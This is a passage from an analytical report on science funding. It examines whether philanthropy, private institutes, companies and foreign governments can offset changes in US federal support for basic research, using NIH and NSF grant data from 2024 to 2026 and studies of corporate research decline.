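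Bush had supplied the best reply half a century earlier, when he wrote that American industry in the nineteenth century built largely on the basic discoveries of European scientists. Many of those scientists worked at German universities, which German states funded and Kratsios credits with turning science into a profession. On this reading, the United States before 1940 shows that one country can grow rich on research that other governments fund, but not what happens when all of them stop. The British case is also weak, because the early Industrial Revolution owed more to skilled craftsmen than to fundamental science. Engineers built steam engines long before physicists had a theory of heat that explained them.

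Kealey also mostly measured economic growth, which depends on many things besides discovery. A country could make more discoveries without its economy growing faster, particularly if other countries used the results.

Postwar American spending is also hard for Kealey to explain. Kratsios reports that industry's share of R&D funding has roughly doubled since the 1950s, even though federal funding also grew enormously. That would be surprising if every public dollar displaced more than a dollar of private money. Kealey could answer that private spending would have grown even faster without the federal money, and national totals can't rule that out.

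Even if crowding out is large, the effect on breakthroughs depends on what research the returning money would fund. A company that finds it easier to hire physicists after a public laboratory closes may put them to work on its next product. Kratsios does show that business spending on basic research has grown rapidly over the past two decades and now rivals the federal government's. This is the report's best evidence for substitution, but it doesn't show which subjects companies fund. They could double their basic research in computing and drugs without replacing any canceled astronomy projects. Foreign governments could fund more of the fields that companies neglect, especially now that China's R&D spending has caught up with America's in purchasing-power terms.

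### How much donors could cover

Donors don't need a profit, so they can fund research that companies avoid. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* estimates that philanthropy supported $27.0 billion of basic and applied research at US universities and nonprofit research organizations in 2024, or 21 percent of the total. The federal government provided $63.3 billion, about half.

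Donors would have to give $6.3 billion more a year, an increase of 23 percent, to replace a 10 percent cut in that federal money. If the federal money halved, they would have to more than double their support. URA (2026), an association of research universities, points out that the $27 billion also includes income from old endowments. Universities cannot raise that income at will. At a payout of 5 percent a year, they would need about $127 billion of new endowment to produce $6.3 billion annually.

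Private grants may also depend on federal ones. Kratsios notes that universities collect overhead averaging more than 40 percent on NIH grants but often accept 10 to 15 percent from private funders, which he sees as a sign of waste. The Federation of American Scientists instead describes cross-subsidies that hide the real price of research. If a $100,000 project really needs $40,000 of shared buildings and administration, a foundation that pays 15 percent leaves the university to find the other $25,000. Both explanations could be partly right. To the extent that the costs are real, a donor's dollar will buy less research when federal support falls.

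Donors are still more useful than their share of total funding suggests, because they can move quickly and take risks that a public agency would struggle to defend. But the Science Philanthropy Alliance (2025), whose members are philanthropic funders, said that philanthropy "cannot replace robust, sustained public investment." Funders have an interest in not being expected to replace government money, but the amounts involved support their claim, at least for large cuts. Even for the FRO model, which began with donors, the Federation of American Scientists wants federal money because there are many more promising projects than philanthropy can support.

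### Private institutes that need a return

Arena BioWorks tried to make basic biology pay for itself. Five billionaires, including the computer maker Michael Dell, put up $500 million for the Boston-area institute, which opened in January 2024. BioSpace's *Arena BioWorks Folds Less Than Two Years After Launch, Blames 'Policy Uncertainty'* (2025) reports that the institute planned to fund basic research and spin out companies to develop drugs. Arena BioWorks (2024) called this a "self-sustaining model."

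Arena BioWorks lasted less than two years. It laid off 30 percent of its staff in August 2025, and its investors closed it that November, citing "policy uncertainty and weak funding," according to Fierce Biotech's *Billionaire-backed Arena BioWorks shutters less than 2 years after launch* (2025). A biotechnology blog post, *Bell Labs Wasn't Built in a Day. Or Two Years* (2025), says Arena had spent only about $100 million. The post attributes the closure to the funders' impatience rather than a lack of money, arguing that they wanted start-ups quickly and lost their nerve when the biotech market fell.

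One failed institute doesn't prove that private science can't work, and most new ventures fail. But the argument that private money can replace public funding requires private funders to step in when public money becomes uncertain, and Arena's investors gave policy uncertainty as a reason to leave.

Episteme, a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman and the researcher Louis Andre launched in 2025, hopes to be more patient. It hires scientists in physics, biology and engineering, gives them near-total freedom, and doesn't make them apply for grants. Andre told Hindustan Times that his backers are using their personal fortunes, are committed for the long term, and can move the money elsewhere if a program fails. The physicist Charles Marcus left a tenured post at the University of Washington to join. Arena's backers had also made a commitment, so it remains to be seen whether Episteme's will keep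 funding it through its first bad years.

Episteme acknowledges that public cuts do harm. In its launch statement, it complains that grant panels and tenure committees prefer safe projects, and says that "drastic federal funding cuts have only made them more conservative."

Hindustan Times reports that the main constraint on Episteme's own scientists is that their work should represent a commercial opportunity. Episteme encourages them to publish but doesn't require it, so some of what they learn may never reach other researchers. It names Karikó among the scientists whom traditional institutions overlooked, and she might well have met the commercial condition, since vaccines sell. It also names the astronomer Vera Rubin, but her measurements of rotating galaxies, which revealed dark matter, offered no obvious product to sell.

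## Whether public funding for basic research is shrinking

The US federal government paid for about 70 percent of the country's basic research in the 1960s and about 60 percent around 2000. By 2024 it paid for 40 percent, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). The amount it spent was still growing in 2024, although people often cite its falling share as proof that public funding is shrinking. Since then Congress has kept the main research budgets almost level, but the agencies have made fewer grants.

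### A smaller share of a bigger total

National spending on basic research rose from $42 billion in 2000 to $145 billion in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Based on the federal shares of those totals, federal spending rose from about $25 billion to $58 billion, while spending from all other sources rose from about $17 billion to $87 billion. The federal share fell because companies, universities and foundations increased their spending faster than the government did. Businesses paid for 34 percent of basic research in 2024.

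Inflation explains much of the federal increase. Prices across the economy rose by a little over 70 percent between 2000 and 2024, so $25 billion in 2000 was worth about $43 billion in 2024 money. On this rough estimate, federal spending on basic research grew by about a third after inflation over those 24 years, or a little over 1 percent a year. Comparing only two years would miss any rise and fall in between.

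Federal agencies committed $194 billion to R&D in 2024 and classed 24 percent of it as basic research, according to the National Science Board. That comes to about $47 billion, which is $11 billion less than research performers reported. An agency and a university can reasonably classify the same project differently.

The official series for all federally funded R&D fills in the years between. The figures below are in billions of constant 2017 dollars.

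| Who did the work | 2009 | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal laboratories and research centers | 53.2 | 51.7 | 63.7 |
| Businesses | 44.7 | 24.6 | 28.3 |
| Universities | 35.8 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Others | 8.3 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| Total | 142.0 | 120.3 | 148.2 |

Federally funded R&D fell by 15 percent between 2009 and 2016, but work done by companies accounted for more than 90 percent of the drop, and federal contracts with companies mostly pay for development rather than basic research. Similarly, after the space race, federally funded R&D fell by a fifth between 1966 and 1975, while the part done at universities grew by about 10 percent.

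Federally funded research at universities also fell, by 12 percent between 2011 and 2014, and did not return to its 2011 level until 2020. It then reached a record in 2024, 17 percent above the 2011 figure. The table does not show the nine years without real growth.

Basic research's share of all US R&D also causes confusion, because it can fall while spending on basic research grows. The share rose from 9 percent in 1953 to almost 19 percent in 2003, was at the same level in 2010, and fell to 15 percent in 2023. Between 2010 and 2023, spending on basic research grew by about 80 percent, but spending on experimental development grew much faster, from $251 billion to $625 billion.

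Up to 2024, then, premise 1 of the argument is true only of the federal share, which fell while the amount of public funding, on the whole, rose. This makes it hard to blame a slowdown in discovery before 2024 on falling public funding.

### What the White House requested and what Congress passed

President Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, would have cut R&D funding by 6 percent overall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). It would have increased defense R&D by 23 percent, with cuts of 55 percent at NSF, 41 percent at NIH, 34 percent at NASA and 16 percent at the Department of Energy.

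Congress refused, giving NIH 1 percent more than in 2025 and cutting NSF by 3 percent, NASA by 2 percent and the Department of Energy's research-related activities by less than half a percent. Trump had already canceled $234 million of NSF's 2025 construction money, so the agency's usable budget fell by less than 1 percent, from $8.83 billion to $8.75 billion, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

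A level budget loses value to inflation. The price index behind the national R&D statistics rose by about 30 percent between 2014 and 2024, so NSF's 2014 budget of $7.17 billion equals about $9.3 billion in 2024 dollars. Its 2026 budget is at least 6 percent below that. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) describes two decades in which Congress kept adding to the agency's duties but gave it little extra money. Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, thinks the agency has lost its standing with the White House but that the congressional committees that write its budget have defended it throughout.

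These committees can set a budget, but an agency still has to "obligate" the money, meaning commit it to particular projects, and the delays began at this step. NPR's *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) found that NIH ran about 44 days behind its usual pace in fiscal 2025 and 42 days behind through early July 2026. Jennifer Troyer, who oversaw grants at NIH's genome institute until she resigned at the end of 2025, said that awards she had signed came back blocked by the health department, the budget office or the White House. Grants used to pass through that stage in minutes, and she hadn't known it existed until they started getting stuck there.

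NIH caught up and committed its whole grant budget before the end of both fiscal years, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) by the AAMC, an association of medical schools and teaching hospitals that depend heavily on NIH grants. Late grants can still do damage, because a laboratory that runs out of money may have to lay people off before the award arrives. The rush to meet the spending deadline also encouraged NIH to pay for more grants in a different way.

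### Why paying up front means fewer new grants

NIH has traditionally paid for most grants one year at a time, so each year of a five-year grant comes out of that year's budget. Under what NIH calls multi-year funding, the agency sets aside all five years' money at the start.

Suppose an agency has $500 million a year and awards five-year grants worth $200,000 a year each. If it pays annually, it can start 500 grants every year and keep 2,500 running at once. If it switches to paying for each new grant in full upfront, it still owes $400 million that year for the 2,000 grants already running. The remaining $100 million would have started 500 grants under annual payments, but at $1 million each it covers only 100.

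| Year of the switch | Owed on old grants | Left for new grants | New grants | Grants running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $400m | $100m | 500 | 2,500 |
| 1 | $400m | $100m | 100 | 2,100 |
| 2 | $300m | $200m | 200 | 1,800 |
| 3 | $200m | $300m | 300 | 1,600 |
| 4 | $100m | $400m | 400 | 1,500 |
| 5 | $0 | $500m | 500 | 1,500 |

The agency spends $500 million every year. Over the first four years it starts 1,000 fewer grants than it otherwise would have, and at the low point 40 percent fewer projects are running. The number of new grants recovers in year 5, but the number of running grants does not return to 2,500 until year 9. In general, a complete switch reduces the number of new grants by (T − 1)/2 years' worth, where T is the length of a grant in years.

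A partial switch does less harm. If an agency pays up front for a fraction f of its new grants, the number it can start in the first year falls to

N / (1 + f(T − 1))

where N is the usual number. Paying for a quarter of new grants up front halves the number if the grants last five years, but reduces it by only a fifth if they last two.

Under the policy, researchers who win a grant no longer depend on the next four budgets, and an agency with few old commitments can respond more easily to a budget cut. But the changeover hurts people who apply while it is under way, and young researchers who need a first grant can't easily wait five years for the number of new grants to recover. Moynihan (2025), in *Alert*, published an anonymous account by someone familiar with efforts to reduce NIH spending, who called the change in effect a budget cut made without Congress's consent. That description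 is fair for the first few years, provided the switch is large.

NIH made moderate use of upfront payment. AAMC estimates that the agency paid up front for about 10 percent of its new and renewed research project grants in 2024, 25 percent in 2025 and 22 percent in 2026. The amount paid this way rose from $964 million to $2.1 billion, then fell to $1.9 billion. By 2026, Congress had limited NIH to the 2025 amount. More than half of the grants that NIH paid up front in 2026 were two-year exploratory awards. Paying for these up front reduces the number of new grants much less than doing so for five-year awards.

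*Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026), an opinion piece in The Scientist, predicts that the delays from NIH's new selection rules will pass but that the shift to up-front payment will last, because the White House budget office wants NIH to use it for most awards. If Congress lifts its limit on up-front payment, the steeper declines in the table could still happen.

### Fewer grants at NIH, then a partial recovery

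NIH made about 64,000 grants in fiscal 2024, 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026, according to AAMC. Most of these are yearly payments on projects already under way. Competitive awards, which researchers win by submitting a new proposal or reapplying when a grant ends, are a better measure of new research. The number of these awards fell by 19 percent in 2025. In 2026 it recovered to 15,680, 2 percent below the 2024 level, despite a government shutdown that lasted until mid-November.

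The continuing fall in the total number of grants is therefore less alarming than it looks. Excluding competitive awards, the number fell from about 48,000 in 2024 to about 41,000 in 2026. Some of that drop is an accounting effect, because a project that NIH paid for in full in 2025 doesn't need another payment in 2026. Canceled projects also drop out of the count.

The recovery doesn't help everyone who missed out in 2025. NIH would have made about 3,400 more competitive awards over the two years if it had kept to its 2024 rate. NIH (2026) also announced a record number of grants to early-career investigators, which would partly address the concern about young researchers if the increase lasts.

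Berg (2026), who ran one of NIH's institutes for almost eight years, calls the budget and the success rate (the chance that a proposal wins funding) perhaps the two most important numbers for researchers who depend on NIH, in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*. The success rate can fall sharply while the budget stays level, which is roughly what happened in 2025. NIH's rate fell to 13 percent, according to The Wesleyan Argus' *Trump Administration Continues to Delay “DEI” Research Grants, STEM Professors Talk Impacts* (2026). The student newspaper also reports that new awards fell 24 percent that year. AAMC puts the fall at 19 percent, and the two figures may differ because they cover different kinds of grants.

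Some fields fared much worse. In July 2025 the National Cancer Institute lowered its payline, the ranking a proposal must reach to be funded, from nearly the top 10 percent to the top 4 percent, according to the account Moynihan published. NIH has since abolished paylines, which makes later years hard to compare.

### A much bigger fall at NSF

NSF funded 8,377 of the 43,532 proposals it evaluated in fiscal 2025, or about 19 percent, according to its *Budget, Performance and Financial Reporting*. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal 2026) uses data from Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks federal research grants, and gives a slightly higher count of about 8,650 awards. That was the fewest since 1985, and down from an average of 11,380 in the previous four years. If NSF had made 11,380 awards in fiscal 2025, it would have funded 26 percent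 of the proposals.

Unlike NIH, NSF did not recover in 2026. By mid-September, two weeks before the fiscal year ended, it had made 6,200 grants (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). It had made 8,600 by the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. If NSF received as many proposals as in 2025, it funded about one in seven.

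The figures from earlier in the year looked even worse. By Agarwal's numbers, NSF was 63 percent behind its recent average in early July, but it made most of its awards in the last three months. *US NSF Issues Fewest New Grants in 40 Years* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by *Nature*, puts the likely full-year shortfall at 46 percent.

NSF says it is concentrating on longer and larger awards, which save researchers paperwork. That can't explain why the total it had committed also fell, from $8.1 billion to $6.3 billion, as Quinn reports. The shutdown could have delayed awards, but NIH went through the same shutdown and still spent its budget.

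Much of the gap was money that NSF chose to hold back. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget. An NSF spokesman said the agency had moved the money to priorities that fit the administration's wider initiatives, according to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion in research funds*. The Times's sources said these priorities included AI and quantum computing. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman, asked NSF whether the White House had ordered the move and suggested that it violated Congress's control over spending.

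Paying for grants up front caused much, if not all, of the remaining damage. According to Wen, NSF staff told *Nature* that the agency had barred them from making most grants in yearly installments. NSF was also paying off the remaining years of older grants in lump sums. These payments make the first year of the switch even harsher than in the example above, but they leave more money for new grants later.

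NSF has two years to spend each year's budget, so it can use the $1.4 billion it held back in 2026 until September 2027 (*The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences*, Physics Today, 2026). Total funding for basic research will have fallen if NSF spends that money on developing products, but not by much if it spends it on basic research in AI and quantum physics. NSF's budget will look the same in either case.

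### Which fields lost out

Congress had tried to prevent a shift between fields by instructing NSF not to cut any of its directorates, its divisions for groups of disciplines, by more than 5 percent from 2024 levels. NSF's cuts in June 2026, described earlier for mathematics, physics and biology, far exceeded that limit. Mervis reports in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that hundreds of basic science programs lost 20 to 30 percent or more.

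By early September, NSF had made 31 percent fewer awards in the mathematical and physical sciences than its average for 2000 to 2024, according to Physics Today. Physics awards were down about 10 percent from their recent average, while astronomy had received fewer than half its usual number. Universities can't easily turn to other federal agencies instead. The Department of Energy and NASA often spend more than NSF on the physical sciences, but much of the Department of Energy's money goes to national laboratories, and more of NASA's goes to companies than to universities.

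The social sciences fared worst. By late August, NSF had made 84 awards in its social, behavioral and economic directorate, about 11 percent of the usual number, and none in most areas of sociology, archaeology, political science, economics and geography, according to Wen. Computer science did better than most fields, but its directorate had made only 474 awards by early July, 43 percent fewer than the average of 838 by that date, by Agarwal's figures.

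NSF funded a record 2,599 new graduate fellows in 2026, up from 1,500 the year before. But a fellowship pays the student, who still needs a laboratory with money for equipment and staff. Member universities have told the Association of American Universities that they are admitting fewer doctoral students because they can't predict their grants.

### Canceled grants

The administration also canceled more than 1,600 existing NSF grants worth over $1 billion in 2025, and a judge declined to stop it while a lawsuit by groups representing scientists went ahead, according to The Guardian's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than 1bn* (2025). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, estimates that NIH and NSF cut or froze more than $3 billion in grants that year. About $1.4 billion was still frozen or canceled at the start of 2026.

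Nadworny (2026), in *After his university cutbacks, Trump announces $100 million for STEM researchers*, reports a much larger figure, more than $11 billion over two years. It covers all federal research money for universities, including grants that the administration only paused. The figure is a reasonable measure of how many researchers had their work interrupted, but it overstates how much money science lost for good, since courts and settlements restored some of the funding.

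Even $3 billion in cancelled grants is only about 5 percent of a year's federal spending on basic research, and agencies can re-award the money. But a new grant to someone else doesn't complete an experiment that stopped halfway, and the money already spent on that experiment may have been wasted.

### The 2027 budget

For fiscal 2027 the White House again asked Congress to cut NSF by 55 percent, to $3.96 billion, and NIH by about 13 percent. The NSF request would cut funding for engineering by 75 percent, biology by 72 percent, the mathematical and physical sciences by 67 percent and computer science by 63 percent, and close the social science directorate. It would protect AI research, which would receive $655 million across the agency. CNSF (2026), a coalition that lobbies for the agency, calculates that the number of scientists, students and teachers NSF supports would fall from over 305,000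 to around 94,000.

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

Congress is unlikely to agree to cuts of this size. The 2026 request for NSF was almost identical, at $3.90 billion, but House appropriators proposed $7.0 billion and Senate appropriators proposed $9.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The final law came much closer to the Senate's figure. A similar compromise would again leave NSF's funding slightly behind inflation.

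At the start of December 2026, a temporary law was keeping government spending at roughly 2026 levels until December 11. The House had passed three of the twelve spending bills for 2027 and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Senate appropriators released the bill that covers NSF on November 12. Later that month, Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the talks as stalled.

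Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January, so some of them would prefer another short extension that leaves the decision to the new majority. Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House Appropriations Committee, also wants limits on "pocket rescissions", in which a president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the year that it expires before Congress can vote. After 2026, rules about how agencies spend their budgets may matter as much to researchers as the size of those budgets.

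### Whether other countries are making up the difference

China is the only country big enough to offset an American decline by itself. The National Science Board estimates that China overtook the United States in total R&D spending in 2024, with $1.028 trillion against $1.009 trillion after adjusting for price differences. Together the two countries account for 59 percent of the world's R&D.

China spends a smaller share of its R&D money on basic research, about 7 percent in 2024 by its official statistics, compared with 15 percent in the United States. Counting both public and private sources, that is about $71 billion in China, or about half the $147 billion in the United States. China's lead in total R&D therefore comes from applied research and development.

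But the gap is closing. Chinese spending on basic research grew by roughly 10 percent in 2024, or about $7 billion a year at that rate. The White House wants to cut NSF's budget by $4.9 billion. China's growth could offset the whole cut in dollar terms within a year, although adjusting for prices overstates how much imported equipment Chinese laboratories can buy. The added spending would not replace the same research, since a Chinese agency has no reason to fund the particular astronomers and sociologists NSF turned down.

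The European Union also plans to spend more. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed €175 billion for its next research program, which would run from 2028 to 2034, up from about €95 billion for the current seven-year program. Member governments must approve the proposal. They also provide most of Europe's public research money, and several of them have tight budgets.

Between 2004 and 2024, Japan's government gradually cut the basic operating grants of national universities by about 13 percent and relied more on competitive project grants. Universities responded partly by hiring young researchers on short contracts.

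Physicists in Britain protested in early 2026 against plans to cut grants for particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics by about 30 percent while the government's overall research budget was rising. As in the NSF dispute, the government could truthfully say that it had not sharply cut the total, and astronomers were among those who lost the most.

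## Whether firms avoid research with a long payback

The evidence on whether companies will replace public funding for basic research seems to conflict. Between 1980 and 2006, large American companies published fewer and fewer scientific papers, and several closed or shrank famous laboratories. Yet business paid for 34 percent of the country's basic research in 2024, up from less than 20 percent in the 1960s.

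### Fewer papers and more patents

The most detailed study of the decline is *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi. They matched more than 4,000 companies on the US stock market to 452,297 scientific articles that the companies' employees wrote or co-wrote. Papers are an imperfect measure of research, but counting them let the researchers follow individual companies for decades.

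Among companies that published at all, the average number of papers fell by about 60 percent, while the average number of patents across the whole sample doubled. A good part of the fall came from new companies that published little. When Arora and colleagues compared each company only with its own past, publications still fell by about 20 percent a decade, and by about 25 percent for companies already publishing in the early 1980s. IBM's output rose from 594 papers in 1981 to 1,212 in 1992, then fell to 602 in 2006, while its patents multiplied.

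Companies mainly cut back on their best research. The number of papers they published in the most influential quarter of journals fell by over 30 percent, while the number in the least influential quarter hardly changed. Even drug companies, which published more papers overall, published fewer in the top journals. European companies made similar cuts between 1997 and 2007.

Investors also came to pay less for science. Among companies with established research programs, each publication was associated with about $900,000 of stock market value in the 1980s, but about $295,000 by the end of the 1990s. Patents kept their value. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply have published more in the 1980s, but prices in 26,884 acquisitions followed the same pattern. Buyers paid more for companies with more publications in the earlier deals, but almost nothing extra in the later ones.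 Scientists acquired in those later deals published about a third less afterwards.

### Why research became less valuable to companies

Arora and colleagues tentatively conclude that companies published less because they were getting less benefit from doing research themselves. If companies had instead become more secretive, they would probably have held back the papers closest to their products first, and buyers would still have paid for good scientists. Neither happened. If research had become more expensive, the research capacity companies already had should have gained value, because it would have cost more to replace, but it lost value.

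Inventions still needed science at least as much as before. Companies' patents cited scientific papers more often, and the cited papers were no older, at about ten years on average. But companies could increasingly get the science from someone else. Universities licensed more of their discoveries after a 1980 law encouraged them to patent them, and start-ups developed inventions that large companies could buy. In a survey of over 6,000 American firms, 49 percent of those that had innovated between 2007 and 2009 said their most important new product came from an outside source. Many companies had also narrowed their business, which should make them less interested in basic research, according to Nelson's theory.

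Competitors were also making more use of companies' papers. Arora and Belenzon (2023) report in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* that rivals' patents cited a company's papers about as often as the company's own patents did in 1985, and about twice as often by 2015.

Another cause may have been a change in how the government buys things. During the Cold War, a company that did the best research for an agency could often expect the production contract as well. Production contracts awarded without competition fell from almost 60 percent of all federal contracts in 1980 to about 30 percent in the mid-1990s, so companies could be less sure of having a customer at the end of a long project. If this mattered much, government policy caused some of the decline in corporate research through purchasing rather than research grants.

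Universities and start-ups have probably not fully replaced the corporate laboratories. Arora and Belenzon argue that large laboratories were better at projects that combined several sciences with engineering. Venture capital goes mainly to software, digital products and biotechnology, and little goes to materials, semiconductors and clean energy. A start-up whose buyers won't pay for science also has to stay in business until it has a patent or a product to sell.

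Companies still have reasons to publish. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) finds that their patents seldom cite their own papers, but that academics build on those papers and the companies later use the results. This follow-on work also helps companies keep employees and improves their patents. If public cuts left fewer academics to do it, corporate science would be worth less to companies, and they could cut some of their own research funding too.

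In the 1920s and 1930s, according to Arora and Belenzon, American companies were most likely to build laboratories in fields where the country's universities lagged. Firms can evidently fill a gap in academic science when they need the results, which gives some hope that they will do so again. But many of those firms dominated their markets, so they had less to fear from competitors than most companies do now.

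### How a small share became a large sum

Spending figures remove much of the apparent conflict. Business's 34 percent of the $145 billion spent on US basic research in 2024 was about $49 billion. Business also paid for about three quarters of all US R&D, or $743 billion out of $993 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Dividing one by the other gives

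49 / 743 = 6.6 percent

Companies spend less than 7 percent of their R&D money on basic research, but their R&D budgets are so large that the amount comes close to the federal government's $58 billion. A later survey found that companies performed $765 billion of R&D in 2024, according to SSTI's *Business R&D expenditures, 2008-2024*. That measure is slightly different, but using it would still leave basic research's share above 6 percent.

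Arora, Belenzon and colleagues reported in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2019) that basic and applied research together fell from about 30 percent of business R&D in 1985 to below 20 percent in 2015. Research spending can still grow while its share falls, since a company that triples its R&D budget while cutting the research share from 30 to 20 percent doubles what it spends on research. Research's share of business R&D had not really recovered by 2023, when companies spent $127 billion of their own money on in-house basic and applied research, which was 20 percent of what they spent on in-house R&D.

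The two bodies of evidence also cover different years. The publication data stop in 2006. Industry research barely grew between 1990 and 2010, and much of the recent growth came later. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows regional technology policy, reports that business funding for basic research rose from $10.4 billion in 2000 to $36.0 billion in 2021, in constant 2012 dollars. The business share did not reach 30 percent until 2016. Even so, companies' publications per dollar of sales had fallen to about half their 1980 level by 2015.

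The 1960s are a misleading starting point for this comparison. In 1953, business paid for 33 percent of the country's basic research ($154 million of $460 million), according to NCSES's *U.S. basic research expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*. The business share then fell because federal spending grew so quickly. Today's share, 34 percent, is about the same as it was before the space race.

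Part of the fall in the research share may also come from a change in measurement. According to NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026), statisticians changed how they classified business R&D in 1998, and less of it then counted as basic research. In the national figures for that year, development rose by $16 billion while basic and applied research together fell by $2 billion. The change probably makes the long decline look steeper than it was. It cannot explain the fall in publications, which Arora and colleagues counted separately.

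### What companies call basic research

The $49 billion is also less certain than the federal figure. NCSES asks about the type of research that federal money pays for, but it uses a model to divide the rest of the spending among companies, universities and other funders. In its survey of companies, the most direct source, they reported spending $36.9 billion of their own money in 2023 on basic research they performed themselves. The $49 billion is for 2024 and also covers research that companies paid others to do. Universities, for example, got about $6 billion from business that year for R&D of all types.

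The survey also defines basic research more loosely than the OECD does, as work "without specific immediate commercial applications or uses," according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. A drug company that studies how a protein contributes to Alzheimer's disease, hoping for a treatment in 15 years, could reasonably report this as basic research, even though it has a use in mind. Such work may produce important discoveries, but the company probably wouldn't study a protein unconnected to disease.

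Drug companies account for 40 percent of the $36.9 billion, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*.

| Industry, 2023 | Own R&D spending | Basic research | Basic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | $114.2bn | $14.6bn | 12.8% |
| Motor vehicles | $30.5bn | $2.6bn | 8.6% |
| Finance and insurance | $25.8bn | $1.7bn | 6.7% |
| Aerospace | $15.0bn | $0.6bn | 4.1% |
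| Computers and electronics | $103.0bn | $2.8bn | 2.7% |
| Information, including software | $194.6bn | $4.9bn | 2.5% |
| All industries | $635.5bn | $36.9bn | 5.8% |

Carmakers reported a basic research share three times that of computer and electronics companies, and banks and insurers reported nearly three times as much basic research as aerospace companies. These figures are surprising, and companies probably understand the question differently. The biggest companies, with at least 25,000 employees, put only 3 percent of their R&D into basic research, compared with about 10 percent for companies with 10 to 19 employees. This is the opposite of what Nelson's argument about large, diversified firms implies. But the smaller group includes companies that exist largely to do research, and statisticians estimated more than half of the biggest companies' figure because of missing answers.

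More spending on basic research doesn't necessarily lead to more published science. *Big Pharma, little science?* (2013) found a slow decline in publications by the 15 largest drug companies and more collaboration with outsiders. The study ends too early to cover the recent spending, but the drug industry evidently doesn't publish all of its research.

The 2023 change in what some companies report as R&D also makes the survey harder to compare over time, because NCSES will not revise the earlier years to match. SSTI's *Growth in real business R&D expenditures comes to a halt in 2023* found almost no growth after inflation that year, after an average of 8 percent a year from 2018 to 2022. The change in reporting may explain part of that slowdown. If companies mainly stopped counting routine development work as R&D, basic research's share of the total would also have risen slightly, even with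 no increase in basic research.

R&D spending by 60 of the world's largest corporate investors in R&D rose 13.9 percent after inflation in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to OECD data reported in IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026). It rose 23 percent in software and computer services and 20 percent in computer hardware and electronics, largely because of AI. In the life sciences it rose only 2 percent, and in cars and aircraft it fell. Government R&D budgets in OECD countries, by contrast, fell 2.7 percent in 2025, after falling 3.7 percent in 2024.

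This growth would add little basic research if companies kept spending the same share of their R&D on it as in 2023. An extra billion dollars of R&D would include about $128 million of basic research at drug companies but only $25 million at information companies.

### A test of delay in cancer research

None of this isolates the effect of a long wait, because basic research differs from development in many other ways. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, tests that effect more directly, using the fact that some cancer trials take much longer than others. To show that a drug keeps patients alive longer, researchers have to wait until enough patients have died, which takes much longer with early cancers than with advanced ones.

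Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 illustrate the difference. A company tested a drug on men whose cancer had spread and followed them for a median of 12.8 months. The National Cancer Institute paid for a trial in men whose cancer had not spread, and that trial followed them for a median of 9.1 years. Both trials found that treatment extended lives.

Budish and his colleagues combined records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for each type and stage. Cancers with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9 percent fewer trials. The pattern was stronger for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones. If companies were choosing purely by the number of potential customers, early cancers should have been attractive, since those patients live long enough to take a drug for years.

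Early cancers may get less research for reasons other than the length of trials, such as already having good treatments or being harder to improve on. To check, the economists looked at leukemia and other blood cancers. Regulators often accept a quicker measure for these, such as the disappearance of cancer cells from the blood or bone marrow, so a trial can finish quickly even when patients live for many years. Among these cancers, those with better survival did not get less research. The economists estimated that Americans diagnosed with other cancers in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of delays, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. That estimate assumes that shorter trials would have the same effect on other cancers as they did on blood cancers.

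The missing trials could result from impatience or from patent law. Companies usually patent a drug before they test it on people, so a long trial uses up much of the 20-year patent, and even a company willing to wait many years for profits would avoid it. An impatient company would avoid long trials even if the patent term started only when the drug went on sale.

Suppose two drugs earn the same profit each year and cost the same to develop, but one takes 5 years to reach patients and the other takes 15. Profits stop when the patent ends, but society benefits indefinitely. The table gives the present value of the slower drug as a percentage of the faster one's, using the discount rates from the earlier example of a 20-year wait.

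| Who values the drugs | Discount rate | Slower drug's relative value |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 3% | 74% |
| Impatient firm, patent starts at sale | 10% | 39% |
| Patient firm, patent starts at filing | 3% | 29% |
| Impatient firm, patent starts at filing | 10% | 19% |

With these numbers, the patent system alone lowers the firm's valuation more than impatience alone does, but fixing either one still leaves it far below society's. Budish and his colleagues separate the two causes in much the same way in their model. Their trial data mostly measure the combined effect, so the data do not establish how much of it is due to impatience.

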